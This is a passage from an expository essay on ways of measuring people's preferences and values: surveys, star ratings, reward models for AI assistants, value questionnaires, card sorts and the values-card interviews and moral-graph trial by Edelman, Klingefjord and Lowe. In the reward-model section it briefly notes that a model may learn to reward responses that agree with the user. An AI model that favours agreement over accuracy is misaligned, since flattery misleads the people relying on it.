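Another remedy is to make the answers consequential, so that respondents believe their votes may affect both what happens and what they pay. Carson and Hanemann treat this as a problem of incentives and sort question formats by whether they reward honest or strategic answers. Consequences give people a reason to take the question seriously and say yes only if they mean it, but can't create a preference that people don't have. Most of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 14 students still reversed their preferences, even though they had money at stake and good reason to be truthful.

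Maya's assistant can use this remedy more easily than a pollster can. It can tell her that if she says yes, it will book a call for six o'clock next Tuesday and message her friend. She'll probably think about Tuesday more carefully than she did when she filled in the survey.

### Stars, thumbs and reward models

Digital services also collect stated preferences through surveys, such as when a video app asks "How satisfied were you with this video?" and offers five stars. Only a few users answer, so the platform can train a model on their ratings to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add that prediction to the score that ranks the feed. The platform can then take into account that people disliked a video they finished, which it couldn't learn from watch time alone.

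People can give stars without committing to anything, so they may give five to a documentary even if they won't watch another. The platform also tends to ask about one video at a time. Maya could honestly give four stars to each of nine clips and two stars to the evening she spent watching them. The platform couldn't work out her rating of the evening from the nine clip ratings, so it would have to ask her about the evening directly.

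Developers of AI assistants often ask raters to read a request and two responses and pick the better response. People can't judge every response a system might give, so developers fit a reward model, a program that takes a request and a response and returns a score. To fit it, they use the choice formula again, treating the difference between two responses' scores as the advantage of one over the other.

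Suppose the model scores response A at 1.0 and response B at 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 0.69. The training procedure charges the model a penalty of −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. That comes to 0.37 if she picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. After each batch of comparisons, the procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of winners relative to losers. A surprising choice pushes harder than an expected one, here by 0.69 against 0.31. Over many thousands of comparisons the model learns to score responses that no rater has seen. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores, which is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. (A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the comparisons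 without a separate reward model.)

This is close to a discrete choice experiment, but with the large difference that a reward model learns its features from the text, and its designers have no list of them. The economist who studied Maya's Tuesdays chose hours and dollars as the features in advance, and anyone can read off their weights.

Edelman and colleagues count both training methods among the approaches that rely on preferences, so their complaint about missing reasons applies here too. Suppose Maya has quarrelled with her friend and asks an assistant what to do. Response A is three warm sentences that suggest calling tonight. Response B is longer and suggests waiting until the weekend. One rater picks A because it is short, another because it is kind, and a third because she thinks people should make up quickly. The form records only that each of them preferred A, which doesn't show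 whether the model should favour brevity, kindness or prompt reconciliation. Other comparisons may separate these reasons if they happen to include a long, kind answer or a curt one that suggests calling. If raters often pick responses that agree with the user, the model will learn to reward agreement too, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Pooling the raters' answers loses more information. If 60% of choices go to A, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether every rater leans slightly towards A or three-fifths feel strongly that Maya should call and the rest feel strongly that she shouldn't. In the second case, it would be useful to know what divides the raters, but a single score for each response can't record that.

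On the NOAA panel's form, the interviewer was to ask "Why did you vote yes/no?" after each vote and record the reason, such as that the programme wasn't worth the money or that the oil companies should pay. Both are reasons for voting no, but they call for different responses. A developer could likewise ask raters to explain their choice under each comparison, and the three who picked A would then give three different answers.

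## Value questionnaires and card sorts

Asking Maya to explain every choice would soon tire her. Psychologists usually ask people once what matters to them in general, and hope the answers will apply to choices nobody has thought of yet.

Most people recognise security, tradition and friendship as things someone might live by, even if they care little about one of them, so they can answer questions about them straight away. One set of answers also has many uses. In a proposal published by the European Social Survey (2023), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as basic orientations that presumably underlie much of what researchers in different fields want to study.

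The same questions work in many countries. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of Schwartz's latest questionnaire. The questionnaire measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, which means roughly that people answered the questions about each of those values consistently. Comparing national averages also requires that equally traditional people in two countries tick the same boxes.

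Maya's general values probably won't change by Friday, even if her ranking of restaurants does. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that Schwartz treats values as fairly stable but reports that they can shift with events in a person's life.

Questionnaires can also be short. According to *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, 10 or 20 questions reproduce the correlations that researchers get from 40. A 21-question version documented by the German institute GESIS has only two questions for benevolence. That is enough for averages over thousands of people, but one careless answer could move benevolence far down Maya's list.

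### Ranking words and rating portraits

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach, who published a book on the subject in 1973, asked people to rank two lists of 18 values. One list has goals for a life or a society, such as true friendship, wisdom and a world at peace. The other has ways of behaving, such as being honest, helpful or imaginative. To rank 18 values, people have to choose between the values in all 153 possible pairs, so they can't just call everything important. But ranks don't show how much more someone cares about one value than another. If Maya puts true friendship just above wisdom, she may value them almost equally, or she may care far more about friendship. She would also produce the same list whether she cared intensely about all 18 values or not much about any.

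Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire uses short descriptions of people. A respondent might read about a woman who thinks it is important to form her opinions independently, then rate how similar they are to her on a six-point scale. The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of 19 values, according to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025). Respondents only have to compare themselves with someone, so they can answer without ever having thought about their "values".

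Schwartz uses "value" differently from Klingefjord and colleagues, to mean a broad goal that applies across situations and guides a person's life. He arranges the 19 values in a circle, with similar motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, caring for people close to you is next to being dependable and roughly opposite achievement and power. The boundaries between values are somewhat arbitrary, as on a colour wheel, and researchers often merge the values into four groups: self-transcendence, conservation, self-enhancement and openness to change.

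Researchers can test the circle by checking whether people who score high on caring also tend to score high on dependability and lower on power. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a stronger claim from the theory, that a single act can promote neighbouring values but not opposing ones. This seems too strict to me, since Maya could help a friend move house partly so that everyone sees her helping.

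Some respondents tick high boxes all the way down the page. To correct for this, researchers subtract each person's average answer from her score on each value, as *AI and My Values* (2026) did for its participants:

centred score = mean of the value's three answers − mean of all 57 answers.

Suppose Maya answers the three caring portraits with 6, 5 and 5, while her brother answers 4 each time.

| | Caring, raw score | Mean of all 57 answers | Caring, centred score |
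|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5.33 | 4.50 | 0.83 |
| Her brother | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Maya has the higher raw score for caring, but her brother's score is higher relative to his other values. Borg and Bardi, in *Centering Ratings on Values*, quote Schwartz's reason for centring: trade-offs between values influence what people do, so researchers should measure how important a value is relative to the others. Centred scores suit an assistant that has to choose between Maya's plans.

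Centring can also remove a real difference between people, since Maya may care more than her brother about nearly everything and not just have a habit of ticking high boxes. And because centred scores always add up to zero, one can't rise unless others fall. If Maya has a baby and her raw caring score goes up by half a point, her centred caring score rises by 0.47 and each of the other 18 drops by 0.03, although she cares no less about any of them.

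### Talking over the cards

Counsellors use lists of values to start a conversation. The Personal Values Card Sort belongs to motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for changing something, such as how much they drink. The cards by Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues (2001), in *Personal Values Card Sort*, each carry a value and a short explanation. "Adventure", for example, is "to have new and exciting experiences". The instructions in CASAA's *Personal Values Card Sort*, from an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, begin with the first three steps below, and a 2011 update by Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues (2011) supplies the other two:

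1. The counsellor lays out five title cards in a row, from "least important" to "most important".
2. The counsellor shuffles 50 value cards and keeps two blank cards separate.
3. The person puts each card under a title, and can write a missing value on a blank card.
4. The person picks out the 5 to 10 values that matter most.
5. The person considers how daily life might reflect those values.

Picking a few cards makes people choose between values, whereas in the pile sort someone could put all 50 under "most important". The Urban Indian Health Institute's adaptation, *Personal Values Card Sort Activity* (2013), also has people rank their top cards. It points out that people can move cards around while they think, which they can't do with a printed list.

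Suppose Maya puts a friendship card under "most important". She might mean being cheerful company or hearing what her friend leaves unsaid, and the card doesn't show which. A counsellor can ask her which she means, when she last acted on it and what got in the way this week, and so learn how far her evenings differ from what she values. But motivational interviewing aims to help people change, so the counsellor isn't neutral, and Maya may find it awkward to defend her videos just after putting friendship first.

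Peter la Cour and Tatjana Schnell's Sources of Meaning Card Method relies even more on the conversation. Each card names something that can make a life feel meaningful. The person picks the few that matter most to her, and an interviewer then asks what each one means to her and what part it plays in her life.

*The Meaning and Purpose Scales (MAPS)* offers a reason not to ask people outright where they find meaning. People can say how meaningful their lives feel, but they find it harder to identify the sources of that meaning, because they mostly hold the relevant beliefs below awareness. A card gives them something to recognise, but it could also suggest an answer they wouldn't have given otherwise. If the beliefs are below awareness, choosing a card also may not reveal them.

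### How well do the scores match behaviour?

Maya's questionnaire put benevolence first, but she spent six evenings out of seven watching videos. That gap is less surprising in light of three studies that compared people's values with the behaviour expressing them. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, and hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related to it. One plausible explanation for the weak result for benevolence is that nearly everyone is under some pressure to help friends, so even people who don't care much about benevolence help them.

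Lee, Bardi and colleagues report in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that research has usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. A correlation of 0.3, often called moderate in psychology, means that a value score accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour between people. Lee and colleagues propose that the relation is stronger among people to whom the value matters more, which would make a single correlation for everyone misleading.

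*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a recent systematic review, is more positive and says studies consistently find that values help predict behaviour. It adds that values often affect behaviour through attitudes, that the effect depends on circumstances, and that a value has to be active in the situation to matter at all. A film can activate hedonism even in someone who doesn't think pleasure is important. At nine in the evening, Maya's phone is full of things to enjoy, and probably nothing on the screen reminds her of her friend.

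An experiment described in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* also suggests that values work indirectly. Participants chose between two courses of action in invented situations, and their choices were related to their values. But once the researchers controlled for how attractive each option seemed, values had no further effect. Values may still have influenced the choices by making an option attractive.

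Much of this research also measures behaviour by self-report. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* asked Bulgarians, Estonians, Finns and Portuguese whether they had done various morally relevant things. It acknowledges that values are more closely related to self-reported behaviour than to actual behaviour or behaviour reported by others, because people want to appear consistent. *Behavioral Signatures* used reports made both afterwards and in real time. Real-time reports leave less room for forgetting, but the same person still describes both her values and her behaviour.

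### Sorting a feed by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have tried using value scores to choose what people see. They had the language model GPT-4o rate posts on X from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorts posts by

score = Σ (weight × strength of the value in the post).

If Maya gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3. Unlike in X's formula, the user sets the weights.

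In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in the 57-item questionnaire. The researchers then showed them pairs of feeds made from posts in their own X timelines, one in X's order and the other sorted by a value they had scored highly. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for interpersonal conformity.

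In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who changed more than one did so in 61.5%. Feeds that mix several values are evidently harder to tell apart, which is a problem because most people care about several things.

Neither experiment asked people which feed they preferred, and someone can recognise that a feed is full of caring posts and still dislike it. The order of the value-sorted feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (average rank correlation 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to show that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about zero. They acknowledge that it would take a longer study to find out whether people choose value-based feeds.

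People may not want their feeds to match their values. Among the 47 participants assigned to the version that let them adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between slider settings and questionnaire scores was 0.39. In separate interviews, one person who valued nature turned the nature slider down because discussions of it on Twitter went badly. Another turned the achievement slider up to get more posts about AI.

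Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, asked people which of two sets of controls they preferred. Their browser extension re-ranks a user's X feed by 78 values drawn from six systems, including Rokeach's but not Schwartz's. Of 12 people interviewed, 10 preferred having all 78 values to having only the single system they had tried first. Since everyone used the larger set second, some may have preferred it because they had learned how the extension worked. The comparison also doesn't show whether they would prefer either version to their ordinary feed.

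### What two people mean by honesty

Two people might both rank honesty first, yet one would tell a friend that her novel is dull, while the other would never lie about it but would change the subject. An assistant drafting messages for them would need to know this difference, which the ranking doesn't record. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three different values cards for honesty.

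Some evidence suggests that people understand value words differently. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans in what each of Schwartz's values meant, then had them rate how strongly posts from X expressed each one. The average rank correlation between two people rating the same post was only 0.201. Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative, because most posts express few values and a small difference in ratings can change the whole ranking. People disagreed most about humility and caring, where one rater was on average about 1.6 points away from the others on the 0-to-6 scale. This suggests that "caring" may mean something different to Maya than to whoever designs her assistant, though the study is about recognising values in posts and doesn't show that her questionnaire score is wrong.

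Kolluri and colleagues found a similar sign in a larger experiment. People who were offered only one value system gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those offered all 78 values gave it 0.07. The first group may have used equality as a stand-in for something narrower, such as tolerance or compassion.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological traits, can reply that a general value is meant to cover different ways of acting. Honesty can matter with friends, colleagues and strangers, and a narrower question would miss what those cases have in common. Schwartz's questionnaire also has three portraits for each value, so misunderstanding one of them has less effect. And it would be hard to explain why people's answers are consistent in so many countries if they understood the portraits in wholly unrelated ways.

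This is a good answer to the charge that the scores are meaningless, but a weaker defence of using them to predict particular actions. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites a finding that people in Turkey attach as much importance to equality as people elsewhere but less to gender equality. Someone who knew only the first result could easily guess wrong about the second.

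Psychometricians can also point out that a general score should predict a long run of behaviour better than any single act. Let r be the correlation between a value score and one act, and let ρ be the correlation between any two such acts. If the acts vary equally, the score's correlation with the total of n acts is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose that caring scores correlate 0.1 with whether people call a friend on a given evening, and that calls on any two evenings also correlate 0.1. Over thirty evenings, the correlation between caring and the number of calls rises to about 0.28. That may be enough for a researcher comparing large groups of people, but Maya's assistant has to decide about one evening, Tuesday, for which the correlation is still 0.1.

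## Values cards: recording what a person attends to in a choice

A values card records what Maya looks for when she makes one kind of choice, such as how to spend a call with a close friend, whereas a questionnaire covers her whole life in a few dozen ratings. Joe Edelman, Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe argue that this narrower record is closer to what people care about and gives a system more to act on.

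### Values as a language for choosing

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's 1977 work on human agency. As they read him, people use their values as a language for describing their options, so that one looks noble and another mundane, or one powerful and another drab. If Maya's friend has had bad news, Maya might feel that texting would be easier but cowardly. We learn something about her values from the word "cowardly" that we wouldn't learn from "I would rather call."

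According to Edelman and colleagues, the philosopher David Velleman holds that values are considerations that stay beneficial from many people's points of view and in many situations. Honesty qualifies because it tends to be useful to different people at different times, while a local or passing preference doesn't qualify. Listening for what a friend leaves unsaid might not qualify either, even if it matters to Maya, since some friends would rather keep things to themselves.

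Ruth Chang, another philosopher, has worked on what people can do when their values conflict. Honesty and tact conflict, for example, when a friend asks what you thought of her dull novel. Edelman and colleagues read Chang as saying that a person can sometimes find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the friend, that explains when honesty should come first and when tact should. Klingefjord and colleagues credit Chang and Isaac Levi with showing how preferences could be calculated from a set of values.

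### From a design course to a chatbot

Edelman came to the subject as a designer. In *Choicemaking and the Interface* (2014), he argued that the menus people choose from lead them towards choices they regret or that isolate them. The notes to a RadicalxChange podcast interview, *Joe Edelman, Co-Founder of Meaning Alignment Institute*, credit him with inventing the "meaning-based metrics" used at CouchSurfing, Facebook and Apple, though such notes are partly meant to promote the guest.

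He later worked at the School for Social Design, which taught people to write values cards. According to the school's *Practices and Methods*, the purpose was to write values clearly enough to use them as design criteria, and to store them in a database. The card titles in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Evaluate Values at Meaning Supplies*, part of the school's textbook, include "goalless wandering", "sweet chilling", "love my turtle" and "epistemic humility". The last is also the title of a card in the 2024 paper.

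People ran the interviews before chatbots did. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *New rules for VETing* describes the interview as a game in which a team questions one person. Each player copies the person's words into three columns: the context, what the person pays attention to in it, and what feels meaningful about doing so. The first player who can form a complete sentence from the columns interrupts and checks whether the sentence describes a real value. Edelman hoped his group would learn how to automate the interviews by doing hundreds of them, and in 2023 he released a chatbot that makes values cards.

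### What a person looks for before choosing

In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) describes chatting with colleagues and choosing one witty remark over another. A record of his revealed preferences would show only that choice. But he had already decided to look for witty things to say, and without that decision neither remark would have occurred to him. He thinks the earlier decision reveals more about him than the choice between remarks.

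He calls what he adopted an attentional policy, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. They draw on research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each of which keeps or drops an option. Someone choosing a restaurant might drop the places that are closed tonight, then the expensive ones, then those too loud for an intimate conversation. An interviewer who follows the person's attention through these steps will find three attentional policies.

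People can't follow every policy they admire. Edelman would like his words to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring, but he can't attend to all of these qualities at once. Adopting one policy therefore means giving up others. Revealed preferences were more credible than boxes ticked on a form because they also required giving something up.

An attentional policy is constitutive if the person regards it as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. This definition excludes attending to opening hours, and probably to price, but includes attending to intimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A choice is meaningful when such policies play a major role in it. The person choosing sees the choice as bearing on her character, and sees some options as nobler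 or more fulfilling than others.

Edelman first used the idea of meaningful choice to repair revealed preference. He imagines Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children need to eat, and who says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. To find out whether that value guided her, an interviewer would ask what else she considered. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have found many different ones, but if she was desperate for a wage, she would have considered a narrower range. In the second case, Edelman would not count her choice as a preference for the job.

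Like Bernheim and Rangel's approach to welfare economics, this counts some choices and not others, but it relies on Janet's account of her own search to decide which. I doubt it should be used in quite this form. Poor people make more of their choices under pressure, so fewer of their choices would count. Janet also does want the job, given that her children are hungry, and an assistant should help her get it. Edelman suggests also asking people like Janet whether they wish their situation had been different, though he isn't sure how to use the answers.

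### Would you send a clone?

Edelman uses three examples to separate constitutive policies from instrumental ones. He watches the road to avoid crashing, and he speaks carefully at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. Both of these policies are instrumental. He also decided to be more honest with friends, after opening up to one of them brought the two closer. The benefits convinced him that honesty is part of good friendship, so he doesn't weigh the pros and cons each time. He calls this a constitutive judgement because it is about what makes up a good friendship rather than what causes one.

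An interviewer can tell the two kinds apart by asking questions. Does the person give a few reasons that all point to one outcome, or many loosely connected ones? If she were sure of getting the outcome anyway, would she gladly attend to something else? Would she let a clone or a machine do the attending for her? While attending, does she keep part of her mind on whether it is working? Edelman says the answers almost always agree, but he bases this on his own experience and offers no data.

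The questions work well on the restaurant example. If the owner offered to open specially, nobody would still care about the opening hours, but hardly anyone would send a clone to have the intimate dinner in their place.

Maya could soon face a version of the clone question if her assistant offers to talk to her friend and send her a list of the subjects the friend seemed to avoid. If Maya would happily read the list and skip the call, then noticing what goes unsaid was only a way of finding out how her friend is. If she would feel that she had missed the point of calling, then noticing is constitutive. She may well want both to be there and to know if something is wrong, which the word "merely" in the definition allows for.

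This distinction is less convincing when someone cares about an outcome for its own sake. Suppose a shopper buys eggs only from hens that live outdoors. If all hens lived well, she would happily stop reading egg cartons, and until then she would let a clone read them for her. Her policy would count as instrumental under Edelman's questions because it serves one state of the world. Yet she doesn't want the hens to live well as a means to anything else, and they may matter to her more than intimacy at dinner. Her concern for the hens seems to fit Taylor's broader definition, a criterion that is not merely instrumental, but not the narrower one, which requires that attending be part of living well. An interviewer might find a related policy that does fit, such as noticing how people treat animals, but an assistant that orders her groceries would still need to know which eggs she wants.

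### Three cards for honesty

A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of constitutive attentional policies. The policies are what distinguish one value from another. Each starts with a noun in capitals naming what to look for, as in "DOUBTS about the claim I'm making due to limits of the methods I used". In a talk on his and his colleagues' work, Klingefjord said the audience could ignore the title and summary, which a language model generates.

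Klingefjord and colleagues show how this works with three cards that most people would file under "honesty":

| Card | What the person tries to do | Some of what they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match claims to the evidence and update them readily | Limits of their methods; the difference between fact and speculation |
| Honest Exchange | Avoid being misunderstood and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasing; openings for the other person to share what they know |
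| Embodied Authenticity | Speak in line with who they are, even when it is hard | Bodily feelings of openness or constriction; chances to speak from the heart |

Three people who hold these values might respond differently to the friend with the dull novel. One would admit that she rarely reads fiction and may be a poor judge. Another would worry that "slow" might sound like "bad" and ask what the friend was aiming for. The third would notice that she felt uneasy praising the book, and would stop.

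### How the interview works

In 2023 and 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues built their interviewer on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. They used it to ask people what ChatGPT should consider when responding to a difficult message, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. The interviewer had four lines of questioning, which we can try on Maya and her calls.

The interviewer usually starts with similar choices, so it would ask Maya what she pays attention to when she wants a call to go well. She might reply with a rule, such as "you should always be there for your friends". The interviewer can then ask what good thing the rule protects, and what she looks at when deciding that the rule is right. Maya might say that her friend never asks for help directly.

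If Maya can't get any further, the interviewer can ask about Maya's own past. She might remember a call when her friend talked for twenty minutes about a new kitchen and never mentioned her husband, who had moved out the week before. Someone with no such story can describe a person they admire. If Maya described an aunt who always seemed to know when something was wrong, the interviewer would ask what the aunt listened for.

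Once it has some policies, the interviewer has to check that they are constitutive. Maya may have said that she tries to finish by ten because she has to get up early, and that would come off the list. A separate set of instructions then has the model turn the remaining policies into a card, which Maya can edit until she is satisfied. It might look like this:

> *Hearing What Goes Unsaid*
>
> Give my friend the time and quiet to get to what she hasn't brought up.
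>
> - PAUSES where she seems to be deciding whether to go on
> - SUBJECTS she would normally mention and has left out
> - CHANGES in her voice when she tells me everything is fine
> - OPENINGS where I can ask without forcing an answer

This is more useful than her original remark about noticing what her friend leaves unsaid. It makes clear that she doesn't want to interrogate her friend.

### When two people get the same card

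People describe the same value in different words, so a developer who collects thousands of cards has to decide which ones match. Klingefjord and colleagues' system starts with an empty pool of cards. After each interview it drafts a new card. Before showing it to the person, the system converts the card's policies, but not its title or summary, into a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It then searches the pool for cards with similar numbers.

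A language model then judges whether a nearby card expresses the same value. Two cards match only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and each person would feel that the other's card fully captured what they care about. The cards must also be about equally detailed, and both people would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight to correct.

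*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), an earlier proposal from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which Edelman co-founded, treated two cards as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situations. The later standard is better because people can make the same choices for different reasons. Two diners might always choose the same quiet restaurant, one because she wants intimacy and the other because she is hard of hearing.

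If the system finds a match, it shows the person the existing card and asks how well it represents what they care about. If it finds no match, it adds the new card to the pool. Maya might therefore judge a card from a stranger's interview. The procedure as described doesn't show her own draft next to it, so she might not notice if the stranger's card had no line about missing subjects. The strict standard should prevent such a match, but it depends on a language model's guess about what two people would say of each other's cards.

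A developer needs this step to find out how many people share a value, but Maya's assistant could skip it and keep the card she edited.

### What happens to slogans

Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. When someone offers "Defund the Police" or "Abortion is Murder" as a value, the interviewer asks about choices that person has made and what they attended to when choosing. They allow that a slogan may have a value behind it. One person may favour flat organisations because she values hearing out people with little power, while another favours them because he values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies waste effort. Others may have picked up the same opinion from friends, in which case there is no underlying value for a card to record.

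The authors expect values cards to be harder to manipulate than opinions, because people learn what a value involves by repeatedly acting on it. A speech can give someone a slogan, but not memories of acting on it. Edelman describes follow-up questions that draw on this experience. For example, someone who makes a policy of being vulnerable can name recent opportunities for it, including some she let pass, and knows when it would be out of place.

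I find this fairly persuasive for people who answer in good faith, and Klingefjord and colleagues claim to cover only those people. But the question about role models weakens it, because a person can describe what an admired aunt listens for without ever having listened that way themselves. Anyone who wants to cheat can also now ask a chatbot for convincing memories.

I worry more that the interview can remove real disagreements. The Meaning Alignment Institute says an interviewer can trace a "bad value" such as "white supremacy" to a relatable motive such as "protecting my community", which the person then endorses. Many people who despise white supremacy would endorse that card too, yet the two sides could still disagree completely about who belongs to the community. The institute says its process filters out questions in which one group must lose for another to win, and that nobody should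 use it to decide them. Developers would then need another way to handle these disagreements, which are often the reason people wanted a say.

### Is plain text good enough?

Maya could skip the interview, write a paragraph about her friendship and give it to the assistant. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text", a term they also apply to the written principles that AI companies give their models. They object that unstructured text gives a system no reliable basis for reasoning about values.

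In their example, a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. Since the instruction doesn't relate helpfulness to learning or integrity, the model relies on patterns from its training data and might respond differently in the next case.

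Edelman and colleagues compare this to programming without a type system, the part of a language that catches mistakes such as putting a word where a number belongs. If a model recommends something harmful, its developers can't easily tell whether it misinterpreted "helpful", "safe" or the relation between the two. Testing it with two principles doesn't show what it will do with three. Adding "but be safe" might make it refuse all medical questions. They don't think clarifying questions solve the problem, because a model with no account of what a value is has no way to determine when an answer is adequate.

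One could reply that a capable model can understand a paragraph well enough, and Edelman and colleagues grant that language models interpret ordinary language remarkably well. Klingefjord and colleagues considered leaving the details to a model's own sense of what is wise and wrote, "This could work!" But they still objected that nobody could know which values the model was using, or ensure that they were the best ones rather than merely average or biased by its training data.

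Some later evidence supports the reply. In the 2025 feed experiments, people could usually pick out the feed that GPT-4o's ratings had sorted by a given value. But recognising a value in a post is easier than deciding what to do when two values conflict. Edelman and colleagues' criticism of "be helpful" also applies less to plain-text instructions that include reasons and examples, as Anthropic's document for Claude does. Still, a leading company's use of such a document doesn't show that it works better than cards would.

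The comparison with a type system is also overstated, because a card is just text. A type system rejects faulty code automatically, but nothing in the card format would stop someone from listing "OPPORTUNITIES to humiliate the other side". The interviewing model has to catch that, and later another model has to work out what counts as an opening in a particular conversation. The format therefore lets Maya see and correct some of the interpretation, but leaves the rest to the model. This makes the system easier to check, though a paragraph that Maya had read and corrected would have much of the same benefit. Edelman and colleagues describe structured approaches like theirs as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

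### Using a card in a conversation

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a system that uses values cards must recognise what kind of situation it is in, select the values that apply there, and judge how well a response carries them out.

Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a conversation in which one of them played a parent whose child didn't want to take his Ritalin. At each step, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the situation and matched it to descriptions stored with the cards. It then retrieved a card, reasoned about which of its policies applied, and wrote a reply. Because it repeated this process, it could switch cards when the parent became overwhelmed.

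For contrast, they had Claude 2.1 choose the most relevant of its written principles at each turn. One was to avoid giving medical advice. Another was to support "life, liberty, and personal security", which is little help in deciding what to say to an exhausted parent. The two conversations illustrate the idea but don't measure how much the cards helped, because there was only one of each and they used different models as well as different kinds of guidance.

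Developers could also use cards in training by generating several responses to a message, retrieving the relevant card, and having people or a language model rate how well each response follows the card's policies. These raters would have a stated reason for their scores, whereas raters in ordinary preference training only pick the better response.

Suppose Maya's friend writes that she is fine, just tired, and there's no need to ring, and Maya asks her assistant to deal with it. Replying "Rest up, talk soon!" in Maya's name would close the subject. Suggesting that Maya call at six would follow her card better, because she could hear her friend's voice and leave some pauses. The card describes what Maya wants to pay attention to, so the assistant should give her the chance to listen rather than listen for her, much as a designer at Edelman's school would have done. In the 2024 interviews,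 by contrast, people described what ChatGPT itself should consider. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

The matching can also go wrong. If Maya's manager writes that he is fine, just tired, the assistant might retrieve the same card and encourage her to find out what he isn't telling her. Edelman points out that people know where their policies don't apply. He doesn't try to be vulnerable, for example, when giving directions to a stranger. But the title, summary and policies on a card don't include that knowledge. Klingefjord and colleagues store it in what they call a moral graph, where each link records that people judged one card wiser than another in a particular context. An assistant with a single card has no links, so it would need something like the context column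 from the old interview worksheet, where Maya could write "with close friends, never at work".

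## What the trial with 500 Americans showed

A moral graph, unlike a values card, needs many people, because each link records what a group thought of two cards. Klingefjord and colleagues built the first moral graph in 2023 and published the full results in spring 2024. Their trial is still the main test of values cards. OpenAI funded it, and Lowe worked there for most of the project.

The 500 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the American population on age, sex and political affiliation, though not necessarily on religion. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The second comes from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters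 used.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about the message they had picked, and 97% of them ended up with a card. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Merging left 85 distinct cards, and participants' votes produced 100 links between the cards.

### When one card is wiser than another

Here, a person considers value A "wiser" than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in that context. This could be because A makes clear what was important about B, an idea the researchers take from Charles Taylor, or because A balances B against something else that matters, as in Ruth Chang's idea of more comprehensive values.

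A person can come to prefer a different value without becoming wiser. Participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, since both are ways of giving a child a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does it better. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between these two a "shift in focus", because the parent has decided that something else matters.

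Most participants hadn't gone through the changes they were judging, so GPT-4 wrote stories about those changes. It first grouped cards that might be more or less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it then wrote notes on what both were really about, what the second made clearer, and what became of each attentional policy on the first. It turned these notes into a short first-person story. In the published example, the narrator used to live by discipline and was often exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator decided that curiosity works better. Participants read the story next to the two cards and said whether the narrator had become wiser.

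A story is easier to judge than an abstract definition, but this one also favors one answer, because the researchers designed the prompts to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. GPT-4 could probably have written an equally appealing story about someone who dabbled in everything and finished nothing until she learned discipline. A participant might also agree that the narrator had learned something about hobbies without concluding anything about a boy and his homework.

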